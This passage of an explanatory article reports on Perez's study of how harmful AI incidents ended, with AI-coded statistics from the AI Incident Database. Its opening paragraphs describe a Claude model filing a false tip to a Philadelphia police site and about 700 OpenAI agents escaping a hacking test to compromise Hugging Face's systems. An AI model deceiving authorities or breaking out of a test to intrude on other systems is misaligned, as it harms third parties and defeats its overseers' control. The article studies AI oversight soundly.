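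In one of these cases, from July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic can examine its agents' work far better than any customer can, so an ordinary user could easily miss a similar action altogether.

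Perez describes a more serious incident, also from July, in which about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, stopped the intrusion, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

These incidents happened in tests and internal work, some with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of the risk to someone using an ordinary email agent. They are valuable because the companies investigated them using their own records, which users and reporters can rarely access.

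### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Besides surveying laws, Perez examined how real incidents ended, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms involving AI. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

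Each model answered the same questions: whether the AI system was central to the harm; what, if anything, stopped the system; and, if nothing did, whether something could have. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
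| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

In 80 percent of the incidents, the models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Because most incidents had no stop, two coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about 63 percent of the time, by Perez's chance-corrected measure. The models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent of the incidents. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided the hard cases himself. He also rechecked 24 of the more difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the answers for five.

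In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available and nobody used it, and in the other 632, nobody had the necessary technology or legal authority. The 80 percent therefore doesn't measure how often attempts to stop an AI system fail. Perez also didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and resumed its patrol, and the incident counts as having no stop even though the mall docked its robots within days.

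The database is also a catalog of things that went wrong. If Joan had stopped her agent before it sent the resignation letter, she would have had nothing to report. Perez concedes that such timely stops are less likely to appear in the database, which inflates the share of cases without a stop.

Few of the incidents resemble hers, and most involve deepfakes, misinformation, biased classification and similar harms. Perez classed only 120 as involving agentic systems, and two thirds of those caused physical harm, because his definition includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Something stopped 38 of the 120 incidents, a higher rate than for other systems, although the models' labels matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped the incident. In 47 of the remaining 82, a stop was available but nobody used it. The technology needed to stop another 30 was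 missing, but only six of those involved software agents, far too few to estimate how often a user's stop button fails.
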